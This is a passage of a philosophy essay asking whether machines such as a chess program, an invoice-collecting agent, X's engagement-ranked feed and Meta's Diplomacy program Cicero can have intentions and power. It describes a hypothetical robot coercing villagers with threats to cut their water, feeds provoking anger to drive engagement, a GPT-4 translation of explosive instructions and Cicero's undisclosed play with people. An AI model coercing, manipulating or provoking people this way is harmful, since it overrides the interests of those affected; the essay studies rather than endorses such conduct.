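List prefers to define agency by what goes on inside a system. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) gives three conditions for being an intentional agent. The system must have representational states, which encode how things are, and motivational states, which encode how it would like them to be. It must also be able to act on its environment on the basis of both. If we can make sense of something by treating it as an agent, List takes this as good evidence that it meets these conditions, but not as what makes it an agent. He compares this to the way physicists infer that gravity exists from the success of theories that include it.

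List's motivational states need not be conscious. A state that plays the role of a goal in steering a system's behaviour is a *functional goal*, whether or not the system is conscious. The chess program has one, since it scores positions by how good they are for its own side and uses those scores to choose its moves.

A thermostat seems to meet the conditions too. A metal strip bends with the temperature, a dial marks the target temperature, and a switch turns on the boiler when the two differ. In an earlier version of the conditions, which Dai (2024) quotes in *Beyond Personhood*, List and the philosopher Philip Pettit require an agent to intervene when its environment "fails to match a motivating specification", which almost describes a thermostat. List would probably resist, because he thinks that some simple systems are best viewed as advanced tools, and because nobody needs to mention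 beliefs to explain why a metal strip bends. But if explanation is only *evidence* of agency, a thermostat could meet the conditions even though we can explain it without mentioning beliefs. List has to say more about what counts as a representation, or borrow something like Bennett's condition.

List's account is more helpful on whether a machine could ever have acted otherwise, a question that Lukes's theory raises. A chess program follows fixed rules, so the exact state of its circuits may allow only one move. List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. The position on the board and the program's aim of winning leave several moves open, because many circuit states fit that description and lead to different moves. The same would be true of a human player if her brain were deterministic. If a real choice required more than this, and physics turned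 out to be deterministic, human beings would make no choices either, and nobody would have power in Lukes's sense.

Leonard Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, compares systems along five dimensions instead of setting a single threshold. The first dimension is goal-directedness. Dung understands its minimal form much as Dennett does, and a chess engine is one of his examples. A more demanding form requires the system to represent how valuable different outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and to choose on that basis. By contrast, a system acting from habit has learned only that certain actions tend to go well.

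Autonomy is the ability to function without someone else's intervention, and Dung thinks that a highly autonomous system also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world directly, without going through another agent. Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over time, and it requires the system to have *learned* that some outcomes are worth having because of what they lead to. Dung calls the last and most demanding dimension intentionality, the ability to act for reasons. He proposes that a system has this ability if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, endorsing or revising them. He leaves open whether there are simpler ways of acting for reasons.

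The table applies these dimensions to a thermostat, a chess program and an AI agent of a kind firms can now use. Suppose a firm has asked the agent to collect payment on its unpaid invoices. The agent reads the accounts, writes to customers, offers some of them instalments, and tries a different contact when nobody answers.

| | Thermostat | Chess program | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal at most: restores one temperature | High: compares the results of possible moves | High, if it compares ways of getting customers to pay |
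| Autonomy | Runs for years unprompted, but learns nothing | Waits for its opponent; may have learned to judge positions by playing itself | Needs someone to give it a task, then works alone; has learned most of what it knows |
| Efficacy | Switches the boiler on and off by itself | Low: acts only on the board | Depends on its access and on how closely staff supervise it |
| Planning | None | Yes, if training taught it to give up material for a later advantage | Yes, over many steps |
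| Acting for reasons | No | No | Uncertain |

The thermostat has more efficacy than the chess program, although it is a much simpler machine. Dung wants to describe different kinds of agency and does not expect them to form a single ranking, so this result is not an objection. But it shows that not every dimension of agency is a dimension of power. Efficacy is an especially poor guide to social power because it falls when a system needs other people to act for it. A general who never fires a shot needs thousands of people to act for him, and much of his power comes through them. Dung says that a language model that only produces text lacks even minimal efficacy, because a human has to act on what it writes. But if enough people reliably acted on what it wrote, that would be a reason to think it had a great deal of social power.

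Goal-directedness and planning are more relevant, because they determine whether a system can find another way to reach its goal when someone blocks its first attempt. The chess program has both to a high degree but can use them only in a chess game, while the invoice agent can use them on the firm's customers.

### Having a goal and having an intention

Even if the chess program has the goal of winning, it may not have any intentions. Someone can want to spend the same weekend with her sister in Leeds and with a friend in Cork, but she can't sensibly intend to do both. Once she decides on Leeds, she stops weighing the alternatives, looks for a train, and turns down an invitation for Saturday night because she will be away.

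The American philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention on this difference in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). A desire counts in favour of doing something, but an intention settles whether to do it. The intention stays in place until there is a reason to reconsider it. It also raises further questions, such as how to get to Leeds, and rules out conflicting options. For Bratman, an intention is therefore a commitment that forms part of a plan, and no combination of beliefs and desires amounts to one.

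A typical chess program has very little commitment to its plans. It may choose a rook move because that move begins a strong five-move sequence it has found. After the opponent replies, it calculates again and switches to a different sequence if that one now scores even a hundredth of a point higher. It keeps some earlier calculations to save time, but it does not treat the earlier plan as settled. By Bratman's standard, the program has a goal and makes choices, but probably has no intentions about anything beyond its next move.

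The invoice agent comes closer to having intentions than the chess computer does. Such agents commonly write a plan, break it into tasks and return to it after each step. If the agent has decided to offer a customer instalments, it has to work out how large they should be, and it should not send her a demand for the full amount the next morning. When the plan governs what the agent does, it plays much of the role that Bratman gives to intentions. An agent that often lost track of its plan would have goals but only weak intentions. Experiments are needed to establish how reliably such systems keep to their plans.

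In *Intention* (1957), the English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave a different account, on which an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, give the example of a man moving a pencil across a page. Asked why, he says that he is drawing a robot. Unlike an onlooker, he knows this without watching his hand. Anscombe called this practical knowledge. In the version that Zhang and Varshney take from the philosopher John Schwenkler, a person who acts intentionally must know what she is doing and be able to explain why, both without observing herself.

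A chess program can display the sequence of moves it is considering, and it does not get this information by looking at the board. But it cannot explain why it is playing, and it doesn't represent itself as playing at all. The invoice agent can give a reason for what it does. For example, if someone asks why it opened a customer's file, it may reply that it was looking for a phone number. But if it produces this answer by reading the record of its own actions and guessing at a likely purpose, it is explaining its action as an onlooker would.

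Anscombe's shopping list example suggests how one might tell the difference. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he puts in his basket. If the detective's list does not match the basket, the mistake is in the list, but if the shopper's list does not match, the mistake is in what he did. The invoice agent's plan is like the shopper's list if the agent treats a mismatch as a reason to change what it is doing. Its explanation after the fact may be more like the detective's list.

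Zhang and Varshney think that no AI system could have practical knowledge. They argue that people learn to give reasons among others who understand and challenge them, and that this requires a mutual recognition of consciousness that AI systems cannot provide. They conclude that AI systems only simulate giving reasons. This requirement goes well beyond the three criteria, which do not mention consciousness. Even if people learn to explain themselves only in the company of others, it does not follow that every participant in the practice must be conscious. Someone who rejects the invoice agent's explanation because the phone number was already in the email can get the agent to change its plan, which is much of what challenging a reason normally achieves. Still, if knowing what one is doing requires being conscious of it, an AI system would have to be conscious to meet Anscombe's standard,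 and nobody knows whether any AI system is.

### Whether a machine's goals are its own

The philosopher John Searle had a more general reason for denying that machines have real goals. As Nanay (2006) summarises it, our intentionality is intrinsic, but a computer's is derived from that of the person who programmed it. The marks on a map are about a town only because people use them that way. Searle would say the same about the chess program's "goal" of winning, because the machine only undergoes changes of voltage that its makers and users interpret as a game.

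For simple devices this is plausible, and *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) gives an example that seems to support it. An American drinks machine contains a device that goes into a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. If someone moves the machine to Panama, a local coin of the same weight and size puts the device into the same state. Accepting that coin would have been a mistake in America, but it is now the device's job. Nothing inside the device has changed, so the meaning of its state depends on what people use it for.

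Dennett replies that our goals are derived too. He asks the reader to imagine someone who wants to sleep in a capsule until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots in conditions its maker cannot foresee, so it must be able to make its own plans. On Searle's view, its goals would still be merely derived from the sleeper's. But Dennett argues that we stand in much the same relation to our genes, since we evolved as machines for preserving them. If the robot's intentionality is derived, so is ours, and if our goals are real despite being derived, the robot's can be too.

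Bennett thinks this goes too far. He agrees that what an animal believes depends on its relations to its surroundings, but denies that it also depends on evolution. People successfully ascribed beliefs to one another for thousands of years before anyone had heard of natural selection. He thinks the relevant facts are how a creature behaves, or would behave, in different environments, not how it came to be that way. Bennett is probably right, but his view does not help Searle. If history is irrelevant to what an animal wants, the fact that a programmer made the chess program is no reason by itself to deny that it wants something.

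Searle could say that history was never his main concern. He thought that brains have causal powers that produce real understanding, and that running a program does not reproduce them. If so, both Dennett's robot and the invoice agent lack real goals, however well they perform. This position is consistent, and no evidence about behaviour could refute it. To see what it implies about power, suppose that while the sleeper lies unconscious, his robot bargains with villagers for their electricity and threatens to cut off their water if they refuse. If the robot's goals are not real, then on an intentionalist view either nobody has power over the villagers or the sleeper does, even though he doesn't know they exist and couldn't call the robot off.

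Whether an agent that is owned can have power of its own is an easier question than Searle's, though the two are easily confused. The invoice agent got its task from the firm, as an employee would. List compares AI designers to parents, who do much to shape their children but do not normally answer for what those children do as adults. The comparison overstates the independence of current AI systems, whose owners can usually change their instructions or switch them off. That control gives the owners power over the agent, just as the firm has power over a human debt collector whom it can dismiss, but it doesn't show that the agent has no power over the customers.

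### Which notion of intention power requires

Whether a machine can satisfy Russell's definition depends on which of these accounts we use to interpret "intended". On Dennett's account, even a thermostat produces intended effects, at least if a desire that guides behaviour counts as an intention. Bennett's condition excludes the thermostat but admits the chess program, as does List's account if he adds a stricter idea of representation. If intentions are commitments, as Bratman thinks, the chess program doesn't satisfy the definition, but an agent that keeps to its plans can. Anscombe's standard is harder to meet, because such an agent must know what it is doing without having to infer it. On Searle's view, no machine satisfies the definition merely by running a program.

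When the chess program passes, it also has a little social power. It forces the woman to respond by putting her king in check, and it does so in order to win. She can leave the table, so its power lasts only as long as she wants to keep playing.

Writers on power did not choose among these notions of intention, because the people they were writing about normally had intentions in all of these senses. The swerving pedestrians help show which notion their arguments require. Both are fully conscious adults who make plans and know what they are doing, yet neither exercises power over the other, because making the other person swerve does not serve any aim that either of them has. The example therefore supports requiring that the effect be connected to a goal, but not requiring that the goal be conscious or that its holder know about it. A functional goal is also enough to distinguish the invoice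 agent from a gale.

The commitments Bratman describes are useful to people because we have little time to think and have to coordinate with others. A ruler who reconsidered everything each morning would probably get less done. But if he could think as quickly as a chess program, he would lose nothing by reconsidering, and might become more formidable. Commitment isn't part of what power is, though it is often a means to power, especially power that depends on credible promises and threats.

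Power also does not seem to require the full practical knowledge that Anscombe describes. If a shop manager gives an assistant the worst shifts out of a resentment she does not recognise, she cannot correctly explain why she is doing it. A strict intentionalist may say that she intends only to fill the rota, and that the punishment is not an exercise of her power. But the shifts keep getting worse for as long as her resentment lasts, and the assistant would be right to think that she is using her position against him.

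The richer notions matter more if, as Zimmerling suggested, power should involve a choice that people can criticise. Criticising something makes sense only if it can change what it does because it understands a reason to, which is close to what Dung means by acting for reasons. An intentionalist who cares mainly about criticism could therefore deny that a machine without this ability has power. But denying this would not help a customer who only wants to know what the invoice agent could get her to do.

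## The engagement-ranked feed: telling intended effects from side effects

A social media feed is simpler than the invoice agent but reaches far more people. On Twitter, which became X in 2023, about 42 million daily users write around 400 million posts a day and each read only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The platform therefore has to choose which posts each user sees. It removes illegal material, selects candidate posts for each user, and ranks them in a timeline, with advertisements between them.

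Advertising pays for the platform, so the company wants people to stay on it. That aim is too general to determine which of two posts should come first, so most platforms rank posts by predicted *engagement*, such as likes, replies, shares and viewing time. In April 2023, Twitter's program predicted ten kinds of reaction to each tweet, including whether the user would reply or linger on it for at least two minutes.

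The feed therefore has a functional goal. It represents how a user is likely to react and uses this to choose what she sees. But its critics worry less about clicks than about anger, hostility between political parties and changes in people's opinions. If power consists in producing intended effects, these effects count as part of the feed's power only if they are part of how it gets clicks.

### What the ranking changes

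*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them. For the chronological feed, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, such as how angry its author seemed and how it made them feel.

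The researchers measured the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much answers varied within the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger (0.47), were more partisan (0.24) and showed more animosity towards political opponents (0.24). They also made readers feel somewhat worse about the opposing political side (0.17). Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75.

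Whether people get the feed they ask for is relevant to power, because a waiter who brings a customer what she ordered has not exercised power over her. At least where politics was concerned, the ranked feed did not simply give people what they asked for. It was angrier than the chronological feed, which already reflects their choice of whom to follow. Milli and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They liked the ranked feed very slightly better overall (0.06), but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (0.18).

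People reported these reactions to single tweets just after reading them. The best evidence on whether X's own ranking causes lasting changes is a field experiment from the summer of 2023. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to the ranked or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Nearly 5,000 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved opinions in a conservative direction on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Most of these shifts were about a tenth of a standard deviation. For example, people who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

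Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranking had changed whom people followed. It showed users more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations, and users who were new to it began to follow conservative activists. People who switch the ranking off still see posts from the accounts they found through it. This explanation is plausible but not certain, since people who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

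Neither switch changed people's party allegiance or their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other. So the irritation that Milli and colleagues recorded may fade or be too weak to show up in a general survey. X's ranking clearly selects angrier posts and can change opinions, but it is much less clear that it makes people permanently more hostile to one another.

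### The garage fire

We can test whether someone intended a result by asking whether she would still have acted if she could have had that result anyway. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn this idea into a definition of intention that can apply to machines, building on one that Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed in 2018. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that action also been certain to cause that outcome.

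In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. Suppose that the insurance pays 100 and losing the garage costs him 20, so burning it is worth 80 to Bob and leaving it alone is worth nothing. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 100, and he would have no reason to start a fire. So he intended to get the money. Suppose instead that a falling tree is about to crush Alice's car whatever he does. Burning the garage is still worth 80 and leaving it alone is still worth nothing, so he still burns it. Destroying the car was therefore a side effect, although he foresaw it.

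The same numbers can be used to distinguish intending an outcome from merely welcoming it. Suppose Bob dislikes Alice, and the loss of her car is worth 5 to him. The fire is now worth 85, but a guaranteed payout of 100 would still stop him. He is glad about the car but did not intend to destroy it. If the loss of her car were worth 30 to him, the fire would be worth 110, and a guaranteed payout would not stop him. The falling tree would not stop him either, because leaving the garage alone would then be worth only 30. He would give up the fire only if he could count on both the payout and the tree.

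Ward and colleagues refine their definition for such cases, in which an agent has several reasons for acting. The agent intends each outcome in a set if guaranteeing the whole set would make another action just as good, but guaranteeing only part of it would not. Bob therefore intends to destroy the car once his spite is worth more to him than his garage. White's "favorable attitude" does not distinguish the case where Bob intends the destruction from the case where he does not, because he welcomes Alice's loss in both.

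The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that needs beans to make coffee intends to get beans, since it would skip that step if it already had them. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision can influence the outcome and the outcome can influence how well the agent achieves its goal. When Bob doesn't care about Alice's car, its destruction fails the second condition because nothing he wants depends on it.

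The new definition also corrects a flaw in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. For example, a program that recommends videos to maximise viewing time scores highest when a user happens to fall asleep with the app running. On their definition, the program would intend the user to "watch" in this way, although it cannot make anyone fall asleep. On the new definition, it intends viewing only where its choice of video makes a difference.

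### Anger as a by-product and as a means

A hypothetical feed chooses between hostile and calm political posts, and its only aim is clicks. Hostile posts make its users angry. In one version, hostile posts earn ten clicks and calm ones six because insults attract attention, and the anger has no effect on clicking. In another version, hostile posts earn only five clicks directly, but angry users come back later to follow the quarrel, which adds four more.

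| | Hostile posts | Calm posts | Calm posts if users are angry anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger has no effect on clicks | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Angry users return | 5 + 4 = 9 | 6 | 6 + 4 = 10 |

Suppose users will be angry whichever posts the feed shows. If anger has no effect on clicks, calm posts still earn six and the feed still does better with hostile ones, so the anger is a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car. If anger brings users back, calm posts now earn ten clicks and hostile posts earn nine. The feed then has no reason to show hostile posts, so by this test it intended the anger as a means to clicks.

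A user might not be able to tell which feed she was using, since both show her hostile posts and make her angry. But the feeds would respond differently to some changes. Suppose people find a way to calm down as soon as they put their phones away. The feed that relies on anger to bring people back would now get five clicks from hostile posts and six from calm ones, so it would switch to calm posts. The other feed would carry on as before. Or suppose moderators remove insults but leave mocking pictures that make people just as angry. The feed that relies on anger would have a reason to show the pictures even if few people clicked on them at first.

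A real feed might gain from hostile posts in both ways. Suppose hostile posts earn twelve clicks, eight directly and four from angry users who return. If users were angry anyway, calm posts would rise only from six clicks to ten, so the simple definition would make the anger a side effect, even though it earns as many clicks as before. The refined definition counts the anger as one of two things the feed intends. Calm posts would match hostile ones if users were angry anyway and they also earned eight direct clicks, but neither change would be enough alone.

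### Whether anger pays on real platforms

Two experiments give some reason to doubt that anger keeps people on X. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that re-ranked X users' feeds for a week during the 2024 American election campaign. 1,256 people completed it. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and a browser extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. People who saw fewer felt about five points less angry while using the feed and about two points warmer towards the other party afterwards, both on 100-point scales. Seeing more of these posts had the opposite effects, of about the same size.

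Neither change had a significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X. This suggests that anger adds little to engagement, but Piccardi and colleagues had told participants to use X every day, so their experiment was a poor test of whether anger makes people more likely to return.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months, with 9,386 participants who used the platforms as they liked. Averaged across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. Participants spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but about 20 seconds more on X. If anger were an important reason for returning to X, friendlier feeds should have reduced the time people spent there. But the five rankings differed a good deal (one simply added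 news stories, for example), so the average does not isolate the effect of anger.

Anger could also increase engagement more directly, by making people reply. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 American X users in autumn 2024. The accounts people followed tended to express values they shared, but the ranking tended to promote posts expressing values they did not share, especially for Democrats. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so these replies may cause the program to show people more posts they object to.

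If that is right, provoking people is a means to engagement on X, much as it is in the invented feed whose angry users return. Epstein and colleagues say their explanation still needs a causal test. Passing that test would show only that annoyance leads to replies. Whether the program *intends* the annoyance depends on how the program represents the situation.

### What the test needs, and what it leaves out

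Ward and colleagues use a standard example from philosophy to show why an agent's own beliefs matter. Louis sets out to kill his uncle, but on the way he is so nervous that he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he did not know who it was. Similarly, a ranking program may have learned that posts with certain phrases get replies, without representing the annoyance that leads people to reply. Knowing what the program maximises would not reveal whether it represents annoyance, since the company's engineers chose the target but left the program to learn how to predict it.

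Anger can also be useful to a platform without anyone representing it. Companies compare versions of a ranking on large groups of users and keep the versions that bring people back. If the versions that anger people keep winning these comparisons, anger helps explain why the feed is as it is, even though the program predicts only replies and likes and the engineers look only at how many users return. By the definition based on an agent's beliefs, nobody intended the anger.

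Ward and colleagues offer a second version of their definition that does not require looking inside the system. To test whether a system intends an outcome, an observer guarantees that outcome in advance and watches whether the system changes its behaviour. They apply this test to an agent trained on levels of the video game CoinRun where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent ran to the coin every time, so it seemed to intend to get it. But when researchers put the coin right in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, which showed that it had not intended to get the coin. A feed's intentions could likewise differ from what its designers trained it to do.

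This version also has problems. GPT-4, a language model, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Its behaviour changed once the outcome was certain, which naively implies that it had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have alerted the model to what it was translating, or made avoiding harm more important to it than being helpful. This version is even harder to apply to a feed, because nobody could keep thousands of users equally angry whatever they saw.

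The behavioural version also applies to systems as simple as traffic lights with sensors. If the side street were certain to stay clear, the lights would leave the main road green, so they seem to intend a short queue. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a broad range of systems, and say that it is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent. So the test is useful for separating means from side effects once we have some other reason to regard a system as an agent, such as that it meets Bennett's unity condition. A feed probably meets that condition. It may show one person a dog and another an insult, and the two choices are alike in that each is likely to get a reaction.

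A system can satisfy the test without being conscious, and without having any concept of anger beyond a state in its users that leads to clicks. The test also doesn't distinguish foreseen side effects from unforeseen ones. Bob knew about the car, but the result would be the same if he had never noticed it. Lawyers sometimes count almost certain side effects as *indirectly* intended, as when someone bombs a plane for the insurance and kills the passengers. Ward and colleagues exclude this wider sense, so anyone who agrees with Wrong that power includes foreseen by-products needs a separate test for foresight.

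### What Russell, Morriss and Lukes would say about the feed

If a functional goal is enough for intention, both invented feeds have power by Russell's definition, because they produce the clicks they aim at. This power is social, since a click is something a person does. Only the feed where anger brings users back also has the power to make people angry, since anger has no effect on clicks in the other. This reflects a real difference between the feeds, because only the first would look for another way to make people angry if its current one stopped working. The distinction may still seem arbitrary to the users, who are just as angry in either case.

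On this view, the shift in political opinion that Gauthier and colleagues found is probably outside the feed's power. As far as anyone knows, X doesn't rank posts by whether they change users' minds about Ukraine. If an owner tilted the ranking on purpose, the shift would belong to the owner's power. But Gauthier and colleagues mention an earlier study that found Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing posts when the company introduced it in 2016, under different ownership. So a political tilt can survive a change of owner and need not reflect any particular owner's aims.

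Morriss's distinction between affecting people and effecting an outcome gives the same result as Russell's definition, if effecting means accomplishing something. The feed that gets no extra clicks from anger affects its users' moods, but the outcome it effects is clicks. On Morriss's account, though, a power can go unused. If anger began to increase clicks, a system that could learn this would start to make people angry without any engineer changing its aim, so it may have had the power to do so all along, as the pharmacist has the power to poison the town. This depends on what the system can learn. A program that predicts only the immediate reaction to each post could never learn that angry people come back the next day, so it would not have the power to use anger to bring them back.

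Lukes would ask what the company, rather than the program, could have found out. With only a browser extension and 806 volunteers, Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking promoted angry tweets, and the company was in a far better position to find this out. On Lukes's view, the company therefore exercised power over its users' moods, whether the anger was a means to engagement or a by-product. This seems right, and it also covers the case in which a company chooses a ranking that promotes anger because it did best in comparisons, without anyone having thought about anger.

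The program itself does not meet Lukes's condition, because it cannot investigate anything beyond the reactions it predicts. That could partly change. Milli and colleagues report that many platforms already ask some users how interested they are in a post and use predictions of their answers in the ranking. A program that predicted which posts would leave a user miserable, and showed them to her anyway, would have the knowledge his condition requires. Lukes would still deny that it had power, since it could not answer for what it did.

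### Lazar on systems that shape people's options

The philosopher Seth Lazar proposes conditions that mention neither intention nor accountability. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) applies its title phrase to computational systems through which someone exercises power over us by largely determining what we may know, what we may have and what our options will be. These systems can help or harm us directly, change our options, or change our beliefs and desires. A program that allocates housing helps or harms people directly. Software that prevents people from copying a film removes an option, and a feed that suggests whom to follow creates one. Options and beliefs can also be connected, as when some people in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment began to follow activists. The ranking made certain accounts easy to find, and the accounts people chose then affected what they went on reading.

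In many of Lazar's examples, the power belongs to a company or government that uses the system. But he thinks a system very likely has power of its own over someone if it can substantially affect her, is able to do otherwise, and is not under the effective control of another agent. A program that applies rules somebody wrote is probably only a tool. A system that has learned its own rules, and works too fast and on too large a scale for its owners to control, may exercise power in its own right.

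X's ranking can probably affect people substantially, at least as a group. Lazar points out that a tiny influence on each voter could add up to a great deal of power over an evenly divided electorate. Gauthier and colleagues measured shifts that were small for any one person, but the platform applies its ranking to millions of people.

The condition about control is harder to apply. X's engineers can change the weight of a reply, which changes what everyone sees, but they cannot check what the program will show each user. The test should be whether the owners control the particular effect in question, and by that standard the ranking is partly outside their control. If the ability to change the weights were enough for effective control, the program would have no power of its own. That seems too strict, since an invoice agent may have power over customers even though the firm can switch it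 off.

The most important condition is the ability to do otherwise, and Lazar says little about what it involves. A lottery drum could have produced another number without choosing among numbers, whereas a feed chooses among posts in the sense that it scores them and would pick a different one if the scores were different. So a feed can do otherwise with respect to clicks, but the two invented feeds differ with respect to anger. The one whose angry users return would change its posts if anger no longer brought them back. The other could also have shown calm posts, but never because of how angry people were.

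The devout tyrant also ignored what he was doing to his subjects. But he could have started to care about their hunger, on his own or after his adviser mentioned it, and reopened the harbours for that reason. A feed that responds only to clicks cannot start responding to anger unless someone redesigns it. The feed has some power over what its users click on, but the company that could redesign it holds the power over how angry they are.

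## The Diplomacy program Cicero: getting people to do what a system planned

X's feed probably changes its users' political opinions only as a side effect. Cicero, a program that Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy, is a much clearer case of aiming at an effect on people. Before it wrote to another player, it worked out its own next moves and which of that player's likely moves would suit it best. Its designers called this set of moves an "intent". If power is the production of intended effects, as Russell held, we can test for it by reading Cicero's intents and checking whether the other players then made the moves in them.

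In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power shortly before the First World War. Every turn, they talk privately in pairs and then reveal their moves at the same time. An attack often needs the support of a second unit, which may belong to another player, and players don't have to keep their promises of support. A player therefore has to get other people to do things they are free not to do.

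### How Cicero planned and spoke

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Cicero plays Austria and could move an army from Vienna to Bohemia if an Italian army in Tyrolia supported the move.

1. *Predict.* The program estimates what every other player will do, given the board and the conversations so far.
2. *Plan.* It chooses the moves that do best against those predictions. For the player it is about to write to, it considers the moves she is reasonably likely to make and picks the one that is best for Cicero. The intent is the combination: Austria enters Bohemia and Italy supports it.
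3. *Write.* A language model that has learned from the messages in about 40,000 human games drafts several messages to fit the intent, such as a request for Italian support.
4. *Filter.* Other programs discard drafts that are nonsense, that contradict the intent, or that would probably make the plan go worse.
5. *Revise.* Italy asks for help in taking Bulgaria in return. The program predicts and plans again, as it does after every message it sends or receives, and its reply promises the support of an army in Serbia. When time runs out, it plays its latest plan.

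Prediction is difficult because people do not always play the best move or keep their promises. Cicero assumes that each player *i* chooses a policy π<sub>i</sub>, which gives a probability to each possible move, so as to maximise

u<sub>i</sub>(π<sub>i</sub>, π<sub>−i</sub>) − λ D<sub>KL</sub>(π<sub>i</sub> ‖ τ<sub>i</sub>).

Here u<sub>i</sub> is how well the player can expect to do given the other players' policies, π<sub>−i</sub>. The policy τ<sub>i</sub> is how people usually play in that position after that conversation, D<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the player departs from it, and λ sets how heavily departures are penalized. Suppose people who have just promised support give it 80% of the time and attack instead 20% of the time. If attacking would be exactly as good for Italy as keeping the promise, the predicted chance of an attack stays at 20%. If attacking would be better by 2λ,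 it rises to about 65%. Cicero relied on what people usually do after such a message and on whether breaking the promise would benefit the sender, so it never had to judge whether the message was a lie.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. Meta did not tell them in advance that they were playing against a program. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

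### Whether Cicero's "intents" are intentions

Bakhtin and colleagues define the intent of a message as the most likely set of actions that the sender and the recipient will take if nobody says anything more. Although this sounds like a forecast rather than an intention, Cicero did more than predict the recipient's part of the intent when it played. It chose whichever of the recipient's likely moves was best for Cicero, and then wrote a message to fit that move.

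The intents also changed with the evidence. In another example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero withdraws its fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England refuses, Cicero attacks. If England agrees only if Cicero also abandons Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies where they are, because leaving would expose it to attack. The intents therefore represent another person's action, guide what the program writes, and change with her answer, which nothing in the case of the swerving pedestrians does.

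Cicero's messages were less closely tied to its plan than they may seem. Its language model wrote what a person with that plan would probably write, and the filter only removed drafts that seemed likely to do harm. Cicero did not search for the message most likely to win Italy's support. It worked much like a junior diplomat who has an aim but writes by copying old letters and having a cautious colleague strike out the dangerous sentences, so that her letters are not very well adapted to her aim.

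Cicero's intents were also short-lived. The program recalculated them after every message, so they hardly amounted to commitments in Bratman's sense. It gave a small bonus to moves that a person who had said the same things would usually make, but a clearly better move could outweigh that bonus. Cicero planned strategically only for the current turn and filled in later turns by imitating human players. Bakhtin and colleagues add that Cicero did not model how its messages might affect its relationships with other players over a whole game.

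But power does not seem to require commitment, and the intents still work as functional goals. They are modest intentions, but they are about what another person will do, and social power requires that kind of intention if it requires any.

### Winning and persuading

Cicero could have won its games by predicting the other players well, without getting any of them to do what it planned. In the same way, a sailor can win races by predicting the wind well, without having any power over it.

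Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate Cicero's tactical strength from its ability to persuade. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, knowing that some of their opponents were programs. Before each round of talks, the players entered their planned moves. The researchers logged Cicero's intents for comparison and used software to extract the moves that players suggested in their messages. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that had not been in her original plan. This is close to Dahl's test of getting someone to do what she would not otherwise do.

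Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but only 10.9% of its attempts to persuade people succeeded, compared with 21.1% of people's attempts to persuade one another. People's attempts to persuade Cicero succeeded only 8.6% of the time. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero is good because it chooses good moves, and that it does not react much to what other players tell it.

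Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games in which seven copies of Cicero played one another and only three could send messages. Depending on the game, those three wrote freely, sent only messages about moves, or sent random messages from old games. Sending only messages about moves worked best, but it gained a copy just 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game) than sending random messages, and the margin of error included zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8 more centres.

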